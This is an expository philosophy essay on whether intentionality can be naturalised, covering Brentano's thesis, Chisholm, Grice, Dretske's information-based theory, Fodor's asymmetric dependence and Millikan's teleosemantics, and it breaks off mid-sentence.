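# Can intentionality be naturalised? Mental content in humans, other organisms and machines

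## What is intentionality, and what would it take to naturalise it?

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something. Beliefs, fears, questions, photographs and road signs can all have it, but most things don't. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and it has little to do with intending to do something. An intention to post a letter has intentionality because it is about posting the letter, but beliefs, hopes and perceptions have it too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out.

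The content of a thought or sentence is the way it represents the world as being, which determines when it is true. Suppose a walker believes that there is a bridge at the mill, and his map and guidebook both indicate one there. If a flood has carried the bridge away, all three are wrong. Now suppose he finds a tree stump with twelve rings, a sign that the tree lived for twelve years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses tree rings as a simple case of one thing standing for another. But a tree may fail to grow a ring in a terrible season, and then a walker who counts the rings and concludes "twelve years" is wrong, though the rings themselves are not. Unlike the belief, the map and guidebook would be only ink on paper if nobody had ever used such marks to inform anyone.

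### Why aboutness is hard to explain physically

Ordinary relations hold only between things that exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that isn't there. But people have believed in Poseidon, and a man can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Dennett and Haugeland give a good reason to deny that such thoughts are really about ideas in the thinker's head, which do exist. The man already has the idea of the diamond, and he wants the diamond itself.

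Thoughts can also be false. In *Perceiving* (1957), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm imagines a German speaker, Karl, who sees a fox and takes it for a dog. A physicist could describe the light that travelled from the fox to Karl's eyes and the brain activity that followed, and every event would obey the laws of physics, but Karl has still made a mistake. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, which occurs when a state has a content that does not fit the facts.

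A thought also presents its object under one description and not another. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The logician Gottlob Frege proposed in 1892 that each name has not only a referent but also a "sense", a way of presenting that referent. Physical relations such as distance do not depend on how an object is described, so Venus is equally far away whichever name we use.

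### Brentano's thesis, and two lessons from it

In 1874 the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano claimed that aboutness separates mind from matter, since all mental phenomena have it and "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it". This is Brentano's thesis, and people have often cited it to argue that the mind cannot be the brain. Brentano remained puzzled about what sort of relation aboutness is. In an appendix of 1911 he suggested that it might only be "quasi-relational", because a thinker must exist but can think about something that doesn't.

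Chisholm moved the question from minds to the sentences people use to describe them. He gave three tests, any one of which makes a sentence intentional:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing named exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because there has to be a tub.
- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause inside it is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes.
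- Swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Many people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, though he was the same man.

Chisholm's version of the thesis is that physics and chemistry can do without intentional sentences, but psychology must either use them or invent special terms that have no use elsewhere. We don't need intentional sentences to describe machines either, even though we loosely use them. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" can be restated, without losing any meaning, as a sentence about which keys produce which slip of paper.

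He argued for this by trying to refute it and failing. One candidate definition, from the logician Rudolf Carnap, says that Karl's word *Hund* means whatever meets the condition under which Karl is willing to apply the word. When Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it a *Hund*, the fox meets that condition, so it counts as a *Hund*. The definition could be changed to cover only the kinds of thing Karl applies the word to more often than not. But if this was the only fox he ever met, then by the same rule it does not satisfy his word *Fuchs*, which is absurd. The natural repair is to say that *Hund* applies to whatever Karl must *believe* a thing to be before he will use the word, but this brings back belief, the notion the definition was meant to remove.

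Theories of signs did no better. On a common view, a bell is a sign of food for a dog because it affects the dog as the food would. If the bell needs to share only some of the food's effects, every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all of them cause some neural activity. If it must share all of them, the bell is not a sign of food unless the dog starts to eat it. Chisholm thought expectation was the most promising notion, which might be defined as a bodily state that the expected event would satisfy. But suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the station, and he meets her but takes her for someone else. The state is not satisfied. The definition then has to add that Jones *perceives* her to be his aunt, which makes it circular again because perceiving is itself intentional.

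He allowed that someone might yet explain the simple expectancies of infants and animals in physical terms and build up from there, and he claimed only that there was "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until then. That seems about right, because the evidence is a series of failures and not a proof. Nearly all the attempted explanations were behaviourist, built from responses and dispositions to respond, and none appealed to what a mechanism had evolved to do.

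Grammatical tests for intentionality also need care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sentences about laws of nature resist substitution much as reports of belief do, though a law is not about anything in Brentano's sense. Sanford's *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* distinguishes the claim that all and only psychological sentences are intentional from the claim that no such sentence is equivalent to a non-intentional one. Only the second claim bears directly on whether science can explain aboutness in other terms.

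W. V. O. Quine agreed with Chisholm that intentional words can be explained only by using other intentional words. Chisholm took this as support for Brentano, but Quine took it as a reason to keep talk of beliefs and meanings out of serious science. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that one can either treat such talk as indispensable and accept a separate science of beliefs and meanings, or conclude that the talk is baseless and the science empty. Simpson notes in *Brentano y Quine* that Quine was answering Chisholm's thesis about language, not Brentano's original thesis about mental events. Chisholm was not simply arguing for an immaterial soul either. According to a note in an online bibliography by Corazzon, he denied that the linguistic thesis points to "a ghost in the machine".

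Quine's option has a serious drawback, because Dennett and Haugeland report that psychologies without intentional terms have failed to predict or explain intelligent behaviour. They also report that psychologists who ban intentional notions end up using them anyway, as when a behaviourist defines the stimulus as the *perceived* stimulus. From about 1980 a number of philosophers therefore challenged the premise that Chisholm and Quine shared. They tried to naturalise intentionality, which means showing that aboutness is real and can be explained in terms that don't presuppose any aboutness.

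### Spots, bells and borrowed meaning

Attempts to naturalise intentionality had a starting point in a paper on language. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) compares "Those spots mean measles" with "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". It makes no sense to say that the spots mean measles but the patient doesn't have measles. The rings, however, can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and it is half empty. One can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and infer that somebody meant it, or should have, but one can do neither with the spots. The sentence about the spots can be restated as "The fact that he has spots means that he has measles". The parallel sentence about the bell may be true, but it does not give the meaning of the rings.

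Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. A natural sign reliably indicates some condition, as tree rings indicate a tree's age, and it cannot be false.

Grice proposed analysing non-natural meaning in terms of what speakers intend. He argued that intending to make someone believe something is not enough. If it were, a man who left another man's handkerchief at a murder scene to incriminate him would *mean* by it that the other man did it. The audience must also recognise the intention, and that recognition must help to produce the belief. Showing Mr X a photograph of his wife with Mr Y is not a case of non-natural meaning, because the photograph would work just as well if Mr X found it by accident. Drawing him a picture of the scene is, because the drawing will persuade him only if he sees that someone is trying to tell him something.

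This account of communication is not a naturalistic theory, because it explains what words mean by what people intend and recognise, and intentions and recognitions already have content. The distinction between original and derived intentionality is based on the same dependence. A state has derived intentionality if it has its content only because someone uses or interprets it that way. The sign "%" means *per cent* by collective arrangement, and an encyclopedia is about Napoleon because people who know about Napoleon write and read it. Putting the encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions does not obviously change this, and John Searle's famous later argument against machine understanding relies on the idea that it never could. A state has original intentionality if it has its content in its own right. Beliefs are the usual example, although Dennett denies that anything has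 original intentionality in his opponents' sense.

A naturalist therefore has to explain content that is original and can be false. Tree rings lack such content because they cannot be false, and maps lack it because their content comes from their users. Most naturalists try to explain it in thought before turning to language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do so because thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication did, and because infants seem to represent things before they can talk. Anyone who holds that content arrives with language can dispute both reasons.

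### What a naturalistic theory must deliver

Jerry Fodor, one of the leaders of the project, wrote in 1984 that what he wanted at a minimum was a statement of this form:

*R represents S if and only if C*

Here C is a condition that uses no word such as "means", "refers" or "believes". Fred Dretske compared the task to baking a mental cake with only physical yeast and flour. Fodor later asked only for a condition sufficient for representation, even if not necessary. Stich and Laurence (1994) reply in *Intentionality and Naturalism* that this demand, taken literally, is too easy to meet. For example, if R is Laurence's latest utterance of "Madonna is daring", then R is about Madonna. This condition is sufficient but explains nothing, so a theory has to be general and informative as well as non-circular.

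A naturalistic theory of intentionality must also leave room for error. Suppose a state in Karl's brain is about whatever causes it. Dogs cause it, but so does a fox on a dark evening. The state would then be about dogs-or-foxes, so Karl would not be mistaken when the fox caused it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it has shaped the theories more than any other difficulty.

A complete theory has to explain both what makes a state a representation and what determines its content. These questions are easily confused, but Dennett and Haugeland's example of a drinks machine helps to separate them. The machine, made in the United States, enters a certain internal state whenever someone inserts a quarter. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa of those years was a coin of the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but it is now supposed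 to accept quarter-balboas, which would have been a mistake in the United States, and to accept an American quarter is now a mistake. Whether the state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" is a question about content, and the purposes of the machine's users seem to answer it. A sceptic will say that the state doesn't really mean anything in either country, and evidence about coins can't settle whether it is a representation in the first place.

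A heart has the function of pumping blood. It can fail at this, so in a sense it can go wrong, but it is not about anything. A theory that explains error in terms of function must therefore also explain why some things with functions represent and others, like hearts, do not.

### Would failure be a disaster?

Fodor feared that if nobody can explain how intentionality fits into the physical world, then perhaps nothing has it, and it is not literally true that anyone's wanting a drink ever caused them to reach for one. He said that the collapse of this everyday psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history. Stich and Laurence think this fear rests on a confusion about what "naturalising" involves. They argue that the fear is justified only if, on some definition of the term, failing to naturalise intentionality would have dreadful consequences and there is reason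 to expect that failure. They consider the candidate definitions and find none that meets both conditions.

If naturalising intentionality means defining it, the attempt will probably fail, but the failure would be harmless, since pigs exist even though nobody has a watertight definition of "pig". If it means finding a hidden scientific essence, as chemists did when they found that water is H2O, intentionality could lack one and still exist, as couches, wars and famines do. It might instead mean showing that a creature's present physical make-up fixes what it thinks. But some real things are what they are partly because of their history. An atom-for-atom copy of a Picasso is not a Picasso, because Picasso didn't paint it, and a perfect forgery of a $100 bill is not a $100 bill. A molecule on Mars that exactly matched HIV would not be HIV without the right ancestry. Things that depend on their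 history in this way can still have physical effects, just as an original Picasso sculpture can kill a man by falling on him.

In the last and loosest sense, naturalising intentionality might mean showing that two things in the same world can't differ in what they are about unless they differ in some other respect. Stich and Laurence concede that failure here would be a calamity, but it cannot happen, because two things alike in every other respect, including their location and entire history, would be the same thing.

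This last step is quick, and it succeeds by making the requirement almost empty. Learning that aboutness depends on everything else about a thing doesn't tell us *how* it depends. A defender of Fodor might also ask whether there could be a world just like this one in every other respect in which nobody thought anything. Stich and Laurence accept that such a world is logically possible, deny that anything alarming follows, and decline to pursue stricter senses of "possible". Their main point still holds, which is that the failure of the theories would no more endanger people's beliefs and desires than it would endanger pigs.

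Their examples do not address another reason for wanting a theory of intentionality. Everyone can already tell a pig from a couch, but people disagree about whether a bacterium that swims towards food represents the food, and about whether a computer's internal states are about anything. Knowing what intentionality consists in would help with these disputed cases.

Accounts of which systems have intentionality fall into three groups. Liberal accounts include very simple systems, such as bacteria. Restrictive accounts set a higher threshold, such as learning, perception or consciousness; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* raises the possibilities that only rational creatures have intentional states, or only conscious ones. The human-only view holds that original content belongs only to humans, or to creatures with human-like language and norms. A restrictive account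 does not imply the human-only view, though it is easy to assume that it does. A theory that requires perception or learning excludes bacteria and thermostats, but a dog, a crow or an octopus might meet its conditions without having language.

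## Can carrying information make a state about something?

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anybody counts them. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to build beliefs out of relations like this one. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) describes information as the raw material of minds. Many cognitive scientists instead thought of information as something that minds read into otherwise meaningless events. Dretske thought this reversed the order of explanation, because a theory of the mind is supposed to explain the ability to interpret events.

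Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a source generates and how much of it reaches a receiver. One throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. But the theory deals with averages over all the signals a channel might carry, and nobody can average contents, such as the news that your grandmother has had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. Dretske kept the idea that a signal has to depend on its source in a lawful way. If your phone rings whenever a stranger across town dials a friend, but only by coincidence, the ringing carries no information about the stranger.

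### Dretske's definition

A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when two conditions hold:

- The probability that *s* is F, given *r* and *k*, is 1.
- The probability that *s* is F, given *k* alone, is less than 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

Dretske's own example is a fuel gauge. Suppose a driver borrows a car and, given what she knows, there is a 0.8 chance that it has petrol in the tank. The needle is above "empty". If the needle is never above "empty" when the tank is dry, the probability of petrol rises to 1, and the needle carries the information that there is petrol. But suppose the needle sometimes sticks, so that it is above "empty" whenever there is petrol and also one time in twenty when the tank is dry. The probability of petrol is then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05), or about 0.988. The needle is excellent evidence of petrol,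 but by Dretske's definition it does not carry the information that there is petrol. Even a perfect gauge would not carry that information to a driver who had just filled the tank, because for her the probability was already 1.

Dretske argued that any threshold below 1 has odd results. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a car is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is fast (0.91), but not that it is red and fast, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost in transmission. Suppose that a sound in your ear makes it 0.91 probable that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing makes it 0.91 probable that somebody is pressing the button. The sound might then make it only about 0.83 probable that somebody is pressing the button, so it would not carry that information, even though each link met the threshold. Dretske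 wanted a perfect copy of a copy to carry all the information that the original carried, which he called the xerox principle. He also wanted information to be good enough for knowledge, which a high probability is not. If you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red.

But hardly anything in the real world has a probability of exactly 1. The philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and information* (1983) that the theory of error has treated some errors as impossible to eliminate since the eighteenth century. Dretske answered that we always assess information against a background that we hold fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but engineers ignore this when they ask what the needle indicates, much as we ignore dust when deciding whether a pocket is empty. He called the fixed background the "channel conditions"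 and admitted that what belongs to it is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. He thought that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature. That is a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, but it works less well for a theory of where minds come from, because somebody with a mind has to decide what to hold fixed.

The reference to what the receiver already *knows* raises a similar worry. Dretske argued in 1983 that one could eliminate this reference by applying the definition again to that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a modified definition that omits the knowledge and keeps only the channel conditions.

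### Why information cannot be false

Information in this sense already has one of the marks of intentionality that Chisholm looked for in language. Suppose that every sphere in some region is plastic, but only by accident. A signal can depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, so it can carry the information that the thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Dretske concluded that even voltmeters, thermometers and radios have traces of intentionality. In his view, people differ from these devices in how they process and use information.

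Still, a thermometer has no beliefs. If a law of nature connects two properties, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other. Anything that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, yet people had beliefs about water long before they heard of oxygen. Beliefs can also be false, whereas a signal carries the information that *s* is F only if *s* is F. According to Dretske, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. When the driver's fuel gauge sticks above "empty" although the tank is dry, it carries no information about petrol, rather than the false information that there is some.

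Most signals also carry far more information than any belief contains. A photograph of an apple in a bowl carries information about the apple's colour and size and about the orange beside it, but the belief "that is an apple" includes none of this. Dretske held that a system acquires a concept only when it can discard the extra information. To recognise the letter A, a program has to produce the same internal state for every A, discarding differences in size, orientation and colour rather than passing them on.

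### The learning period

Dretske used maps to explain how a representation can be wrong. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water in a certain place, even if there is none, because map-makers give blue ink the function of carrying that information. If a map-maker is ignorant or careless, a patch may fail to carry it and so misrepresent the place. Nobody assigns functions to neurons, so Dretske proposed that neural states acquire theirs when a creature learns a concept.

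A teacher shows a child some birds and some things that are not birds, and corrects her mistakes. If the lessons succeed, the child comes to have an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. Dretske remarked that how this happens was, as far as he was concerned, a miracle. Later she sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has set off a state that developed to carry information about birds, so she has a false belief.

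The same idea was meant to explain why a child taught with samples of water learns to respond to water and not to oxygen. Every sample contains oxygen atoms, but the child has not become sensitive to oxygen. The teacher can confirm this by showing her some rust, which also contains oxygen.

Dretske wanted his account of knowledge to cover animals as well as people, so that a frog, a rat, an ape or his own dog could know things without having reasons or justifications for them.

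### The disjunction problem

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called the appeal to learning "ingenious but hopeless" because, he argued, the learning period does nothing to solve the disjunction problem. The paper's title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske and Dennis Stampe were working on theories of this sort.

Suppose that Karl passes 100 animals on his evening walks, of which 10 are dogs, 10 are foxes and 80 are sheep. A brain state, D, occurs every time he passes a dog. It also occurs for two of the foxes, when the light is bad, but never for a sheep. When D occurs, the probability that the animal is a dog is 10/12, or about 0.83, and the probability that it is a dog or a fox is 1. By Dretske's definition, D therefore carries the information that the animal is a dog or a fox, but not that it is a dog. If the content of D is simply the information it carries,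 D means "dog or fox" and Karl was right all twelve times, whereas we would like to say that D means "dog" and that he made two mistakes.

The difficulty doesn't depend on these numbers. If anything besides dogs ever causes D, we can add that cause to the content with an "or", and D will then correlate better with the longer description, while every apparent error becomes a truth. The extra cause doesn't have to look like a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists LSD, brain tumours and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" among the things that might trigger a dog-state. Another candidate is the pattern of light on the retina, which is present whenever Karl sees a dog.

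Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that a belief can be false if it only has to be positively correlated with its content, rather than guarantee it. But correlation alone doesn't settle what the content is. D raises the probability of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.83, so it could mean "dog" and be wrong about two foxes. It also raises the probability of "dog or fox" from 0.2 to 1, and of "fox" from 0.1 to 0.17. Sober, Shapiro and Roche look for a reason to prefer "dog" in the circumstances in which natural selection favours the simpler content.

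Dretske thought that training supplied the reason. A teacher makes sure that only dogs cause D while Karl is learning, and nothing that causes it afterwards counts towards its content. Fodor first objected that learning has no definite end, and that if only learned states can misrepresent, innate ones can never be false. But he thought the proposal would fail even if a whistle blew at the end of training and the pupil had made no mistakes before it. Suppose Karl sees a fox in poor light the day after the whistle, and D occurs. D would also have occurred if he had seen the same fox in the same light two days earlier. Since Dretske's theory is about lawful connections, it has to count what would have happened as well as what did. Karl's training therefore connected D with dogs-or-foxes, and he is not mistaken about the fox.

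One could reply that the teacher would have corrected Karl. Fodor agreed that this is a real difference between the dogs and the fox, but he thought a naturalist could not use it. Using it would make the content of D depend on what the teacher *intends* Karl to learn, and intentions already have content. The reply also doesn't cover wild animals that learn without a teacher.

### Bacteria with magnets

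Stampe ruled out the unwanted causes in another way, by counting only what causes a state under normal conditions. He held that even tree rings can misrepresent a tree's age if drought or wood-boring insects have interfered with them. Fodor objected. He asked why, if insects have gnawed extra rings into a trunk, we should say that the rings misrepresent the tree's age rather than that they accurately represent the insects' work.

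Fodor thought we can trust our intuitions about what is normal for a thing only when it is *for* something. The diameter of a coin in a man's pocket varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, but there is no reason to say that the coin represents the air temperature and misrepresents it when he has a fever. A thermometer can misrepresent the temperature because measuring temperature is what it is for. People decided what thermometers are for, but a naturalist needs things that are for something without anyone having intended it. At this stage, Fodor thought biology might supply them.

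Dretske made a similar move in 1986. If a doorbell rings because of a fault, its ringing does not indicate that anyone has pressed the button. As Feser (2010) explains in a blog post on Dretske's argument, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has, because the bell's function is to let us know when someone does. Dretske called this functional meaning. But the bell gets its function from us, so he looked for a natural function, and for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake".

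Dretske found a promising candidate in magnetotactic ocean bacteria for which oxygen is deadly. Magnetotactic bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, which turn them to line up with the Earth's magnetic field. The turning is mechanical, like that of a compass needle, and happens even to dead cells. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), these bacteria respond to high oxygen levels by swimming towards magnetic north in the northern hemisphere and towards magnetic south in the southern hemisphere. Both directions lead down, to water with the lower oxygen levels they prefer.

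Suppose someone holds a bar magnet nearby, and a northern bacterium follows it up into oxygen-rich water and dies. If the function of the magnetosomes is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented where it is. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate local magnetic north. The bar magnet changed the direction of local magnetic north, so on this description the magnetosomes worked correctly and the bacterium was just unlucky. We can't tell which function they have from which bacteria survived, because the survivors reached oxygen-free water *by* following the magnetic field. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

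The biology is also more complicated than the example. The Woods Hole report describes a barbell-shaped bacterium in New England that responds to high oxygen levels by swimming south, the opposite of what biologists had observed in the northern hemisphere. This is a reason for caution when inferring an organ's function from a plausible story about what it does, though it doesn't help us decide what any magnetosome is about.

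Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of distal content, and it arises for human perception as well as for bacteria. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state is about the chair, not the light that reaches your eyes. A theory based on information has to explain why the state is about the distant object when it correlates at least as well with the nearer one.

Giving the bacterium a second sense would not be enough. If it could also detect light, the state that directs it might mean either "oxygen-free water" or "local magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to *learn* any number of new signs of the same thing. A dog may learn to recognise its owner's arrival by the sound of her footsteps, then her car, then her keys. Dretske argued that because there is no fixed list of such signs for the dog's state to mean, it means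 that the owner has arrived. The bacterium can't learn new signs, so its state has no determinate content.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this works, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites exchanges on the question from 1987 to 2022. One problem is that a dog has learned only finitely many signs at any given time, and it is unclear why the signs it might learn next year should affect what its state means today.

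### What learning adds in Dretske's 1988 theory

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske seems to have stopped requiring learning for every kind of determinate content. He still required it for the kind that explains what a creature does. An example from his 1983 summary helps to show what he was after. A friend's agreed signal is three quick knocks, a pause and three more. This pattern makes you believe that he has arrived. The knocking also rattles the windows and frightens a fly, but any knocking of the same loudness would have done that. Only in your case does the information carried by the knocks make a difference. Dretske wanted to show that an internal state, too, can affect behaviour because of what it indicates, and he thought learning by reward was how this comes about. We can follow the process in a rat:

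1. The rat has an internal state, C, that occurs when a lamp is on. C indicates that the lamp is on in the same sense as tree rings indicate age, and indicating it is not yet C's function.
2. Pressing a lever brings food when the lamp is on and nothing when it is off. At first the rat presses at random.
3. The presses that pay off are the ones the rat makes while C is occurring, so the connection between C and pressing grows stronger. It grows stronger *because* C indicates that the lamp is on. If C had come and gone at random, pressing would have paid no better in its presence.
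4. C now causes the rat to press. Since it acquired this role because of what it indicates, it has also acquired the function of indicating that the lamp is on.
5. One day a reflection sets off C when the lamp is off, and the rat presses the lever. C has failed to perform its function, and the rat has misrepresented its surroundings.

This partly answers Fodor. If the reflection had appeared during training, pressing would have brought no food, and the connection would have weakened. The consequences of the rat's own behaviour correct the connection, so nobody has to intend anything. But they don't completely settle the content. The rat was rewarded with food, so perhaps the function of C is to indicate that pressing will bring food, not that the lamp is on. Dretske's strict notion of indication also causes trouble, because it requires C to guarantee during training that the lamp is on, at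 least while the channel conditions hold, and real learning seldom meets that requirement.

Dretske's theory includes any animal whose internal indicators come to control its behaviour through learning of this kind. Rats, dogs and infants who cannot yet talk meet this condition, and in principle insects and octopuses could too. The theory is restrictive, but much less so than the human-only view. It excludes bacteria because evolution, not learning, connected their magnets to their movements. It also excludes thermostats because a designer gave their parts the function of indicating temperature. Dretske had a similar objection to crediting ordinary computers with meanings of their own.

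Dretske's 1988 theory also implies that content does not explain some behaviour in animals that can learn. If a frog snaps at small dark moving things only because it inherited the wiring, what its visual state is about does not explain the snap in Dretske's sense.

The stronger requirement of 1986, that misrepresentation requires learning, is harder to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems, and some psychologists think people are born with certain core concepts. Suppose a newly hatched chick instinctively flinches from a harmless shadow. We would naturally say it has made a mistake, even though it hasn't learned anything yet. Dropping the requirement lets us say so, but we then have to explain again why the chick's state is about a predator rather than the dark patch on its retina.

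### Fodor's alternative

Fodor had doubts about functions as well. In 1984 he had noticed that they seem to imply that a belief-forming mechanism working normally in normal circumstances never produces a false belief. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), he proposed a theory that does not appeal to learning, evolution or purposes. Cummins notes in *Covariance II* that Fodor assumed from the start that mental representations are language-like symbols. Fodor's question was what makes one of these symbols mean "dog".

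His answer was that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do. Karl has to mistake a fox for a dog before it can have this effect on him, but he doesn't have to mistake a dog for anything. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a symbol "X" means X if:

- It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
- If anything that is not an X causes "X"s, it does so only because Xs cause them, while Xs do not cause them only because it does.
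- This dependence holds at a single time, and does not consist merely in one connection's having come before another.

To apply the theory to Karl, we imagine breaking each connection in turn. If dogs could no longer cause the symbol in him, foxes would stop causing it too, since they did so only because he mistook them for dogs. If foxes could no longer cause it, perhaps because he had learned to tell the two apart, dogs would still cause it. The connection with foxes therefore depends on the connection with dogs and not the other way round, so on this theory the symbol means "dog" and Karl was wrong about the fox.

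"Dog or fox" fails the same test. If dogs stopped causing the symbol, the law that dogs or foxes cause it would fail, but if that law failed, dogs could still cause the symbol. The theory also covers thoughts that are not mistakes. The question about Fido can make Karl think of dogs, but only because he has a symbol that dogs can trigger.

The condition about time is meant to exclude cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did first, but salivation is not a thought about food.

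The theory does not require learning, so it allows innate symbols to have content and does not exclude any species by definition. Fodor nevertheless denied that paramecia have mental representations.

Not everyone thinks Fodor solved the disjunction problem. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reports a conversation with three people connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught for many years. They said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the problem. The writer thought this was too harsh and believed Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

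One reason for doubt is that Fodor's conditions are very hard to meet. A well-placed electrode could presumably produce the dog-symbol in Karl's brain even if dogs could not, in which case the second condition fails. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this objection in 1994, and it applies to almost every symbol in anyone's head.

The problem of distal content also returns. Dogs affect Karl through patterns on his retina. Suppose there is just one such pattern. If dogs changed their appearance, they would no longer cause the symbol, but the old pattern still would. The connection with dogs therefore depends on the connection with the pattern, so on this theory the symbol means the pattern. In reality there are many patterns, as well as many sounds and smells, and none of them is fundamental, so the theory may not assign the symbol any meaning at all.

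Things that people can't tell apart pose a further difficulty. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once took both to be jade and could not distinguish them. Breaking either mineral's connection with the symbol would have broken the other's, so neither connection depended one-way on the other, and the symbol could have meant neither mineral. By the same reasoning, it could not have meant jade. Mariano argues in *Double Disjunctivitis* that there is also a problem in the other direction, because a single property can be lawfully connected to several symbols.

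But the main objection to Fodor's theory is about where the dependence comes from. Karl's symbol is a pattern of activity in his neurons, and many things ought to be able to produce such a pattern, so it is unclear why foxes should be able to do it only because dogs can. The obvious explanation is that the symbol means "dog" and that Karl takes the fox for a dog. But this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, which was supposed to explain the meaning. Fodor could reply that he offered only a sufficient condition for meaning, stated in non-semantic terms, and didn't have to say what makes a brain satisfy it. That would save the theory from circularity, but without a non-semantic explanation of the dependence we would have little reason to believe that anyone's brain satisfies the condition.

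## Can biological function explain how a state can be false?

A heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use this feature of functions to explain error. If a state of a monkey's brain has the function of occurring when there is an eagle overhead, it still has that function when a cloud triggers it, and the state is then false. Dretske's theory of learned functions belongs to this family. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published theories of this kind in 1984, also appeal directly to natural selection, so inherited states can be false too.

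### What a proper function is

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps to explain why there are hearts today, because pumping well helped animals leave more descendants, while the noise made no difference. Millikan calls pumping the heart's "proper function", using "proper" in its old sense of "own". Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why selection preserved them, or why people or animals copied them. A particular heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, so it keeps that function even if an injury stops it from pumping.

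Functions in this sense don't depend on what usually happens. Millikan points out in *Naturalizing Intentionality* that camouflage has the function of hiding small animals from predators, although predators eat most members of most small species. Functions also don't determine what ought to happen. Papineau (2022) remarks in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* that human knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to hit people.

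Some philosophers of biology do not accept this historical definition. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does. But a heart that can't pump contributes nothing to the circulation, so on this view it is hard to say what it is failing to do. Defenders of the historical definition have also had to refine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a penguin's flippers, which evolved from wings but no longer have the function of flight. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection.

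Genes are only one source of proper functions. People go on making screwdrivers because earlier ones turned screws, and a child goes on pestering for sweets because pestering sometimes works. Millikan extends the idea to words and uses it to answer a puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

But many states are new and so have no predecessors. Millikan explains their functions as derived proper functions. Suppose a chameleon settles on a branch of an unusual brown, and its skin turns a shade no chameleon has ever been. The mechanism that changes its colour has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it, so the new shade has the derived function of matching this branch. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anyone had before him. The thought can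 get its function from the system that builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts, and the concepts can get theirs from learning.

Millikan thinks unfulfilled functions explain part of what puzzled Brentano. A stomach has the function of digesting food even if the food never arrives, so it has a sort of relation to something that doesn't exist. But a stomach isn't about anything, so she adds further conditions for representation.

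### Producers, consumers and the mapping rule

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Millikan calls the first beaver the producer of the signal and the others its consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when a frog's visual system produces a signal that its tongue-aiming mechanism consumes. A stomach has a function but no content because it doesn't make signals for another mechanism to use.

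The splash belongs to a set of possible signals that differ in time and place. A splash here and now goes with danger here and now, and a splash upstream this evening would go with danger upstream this evening. Millikan calls this pairing a mapping rule. On her theory, a factual signal R means that C when three conditions hold:

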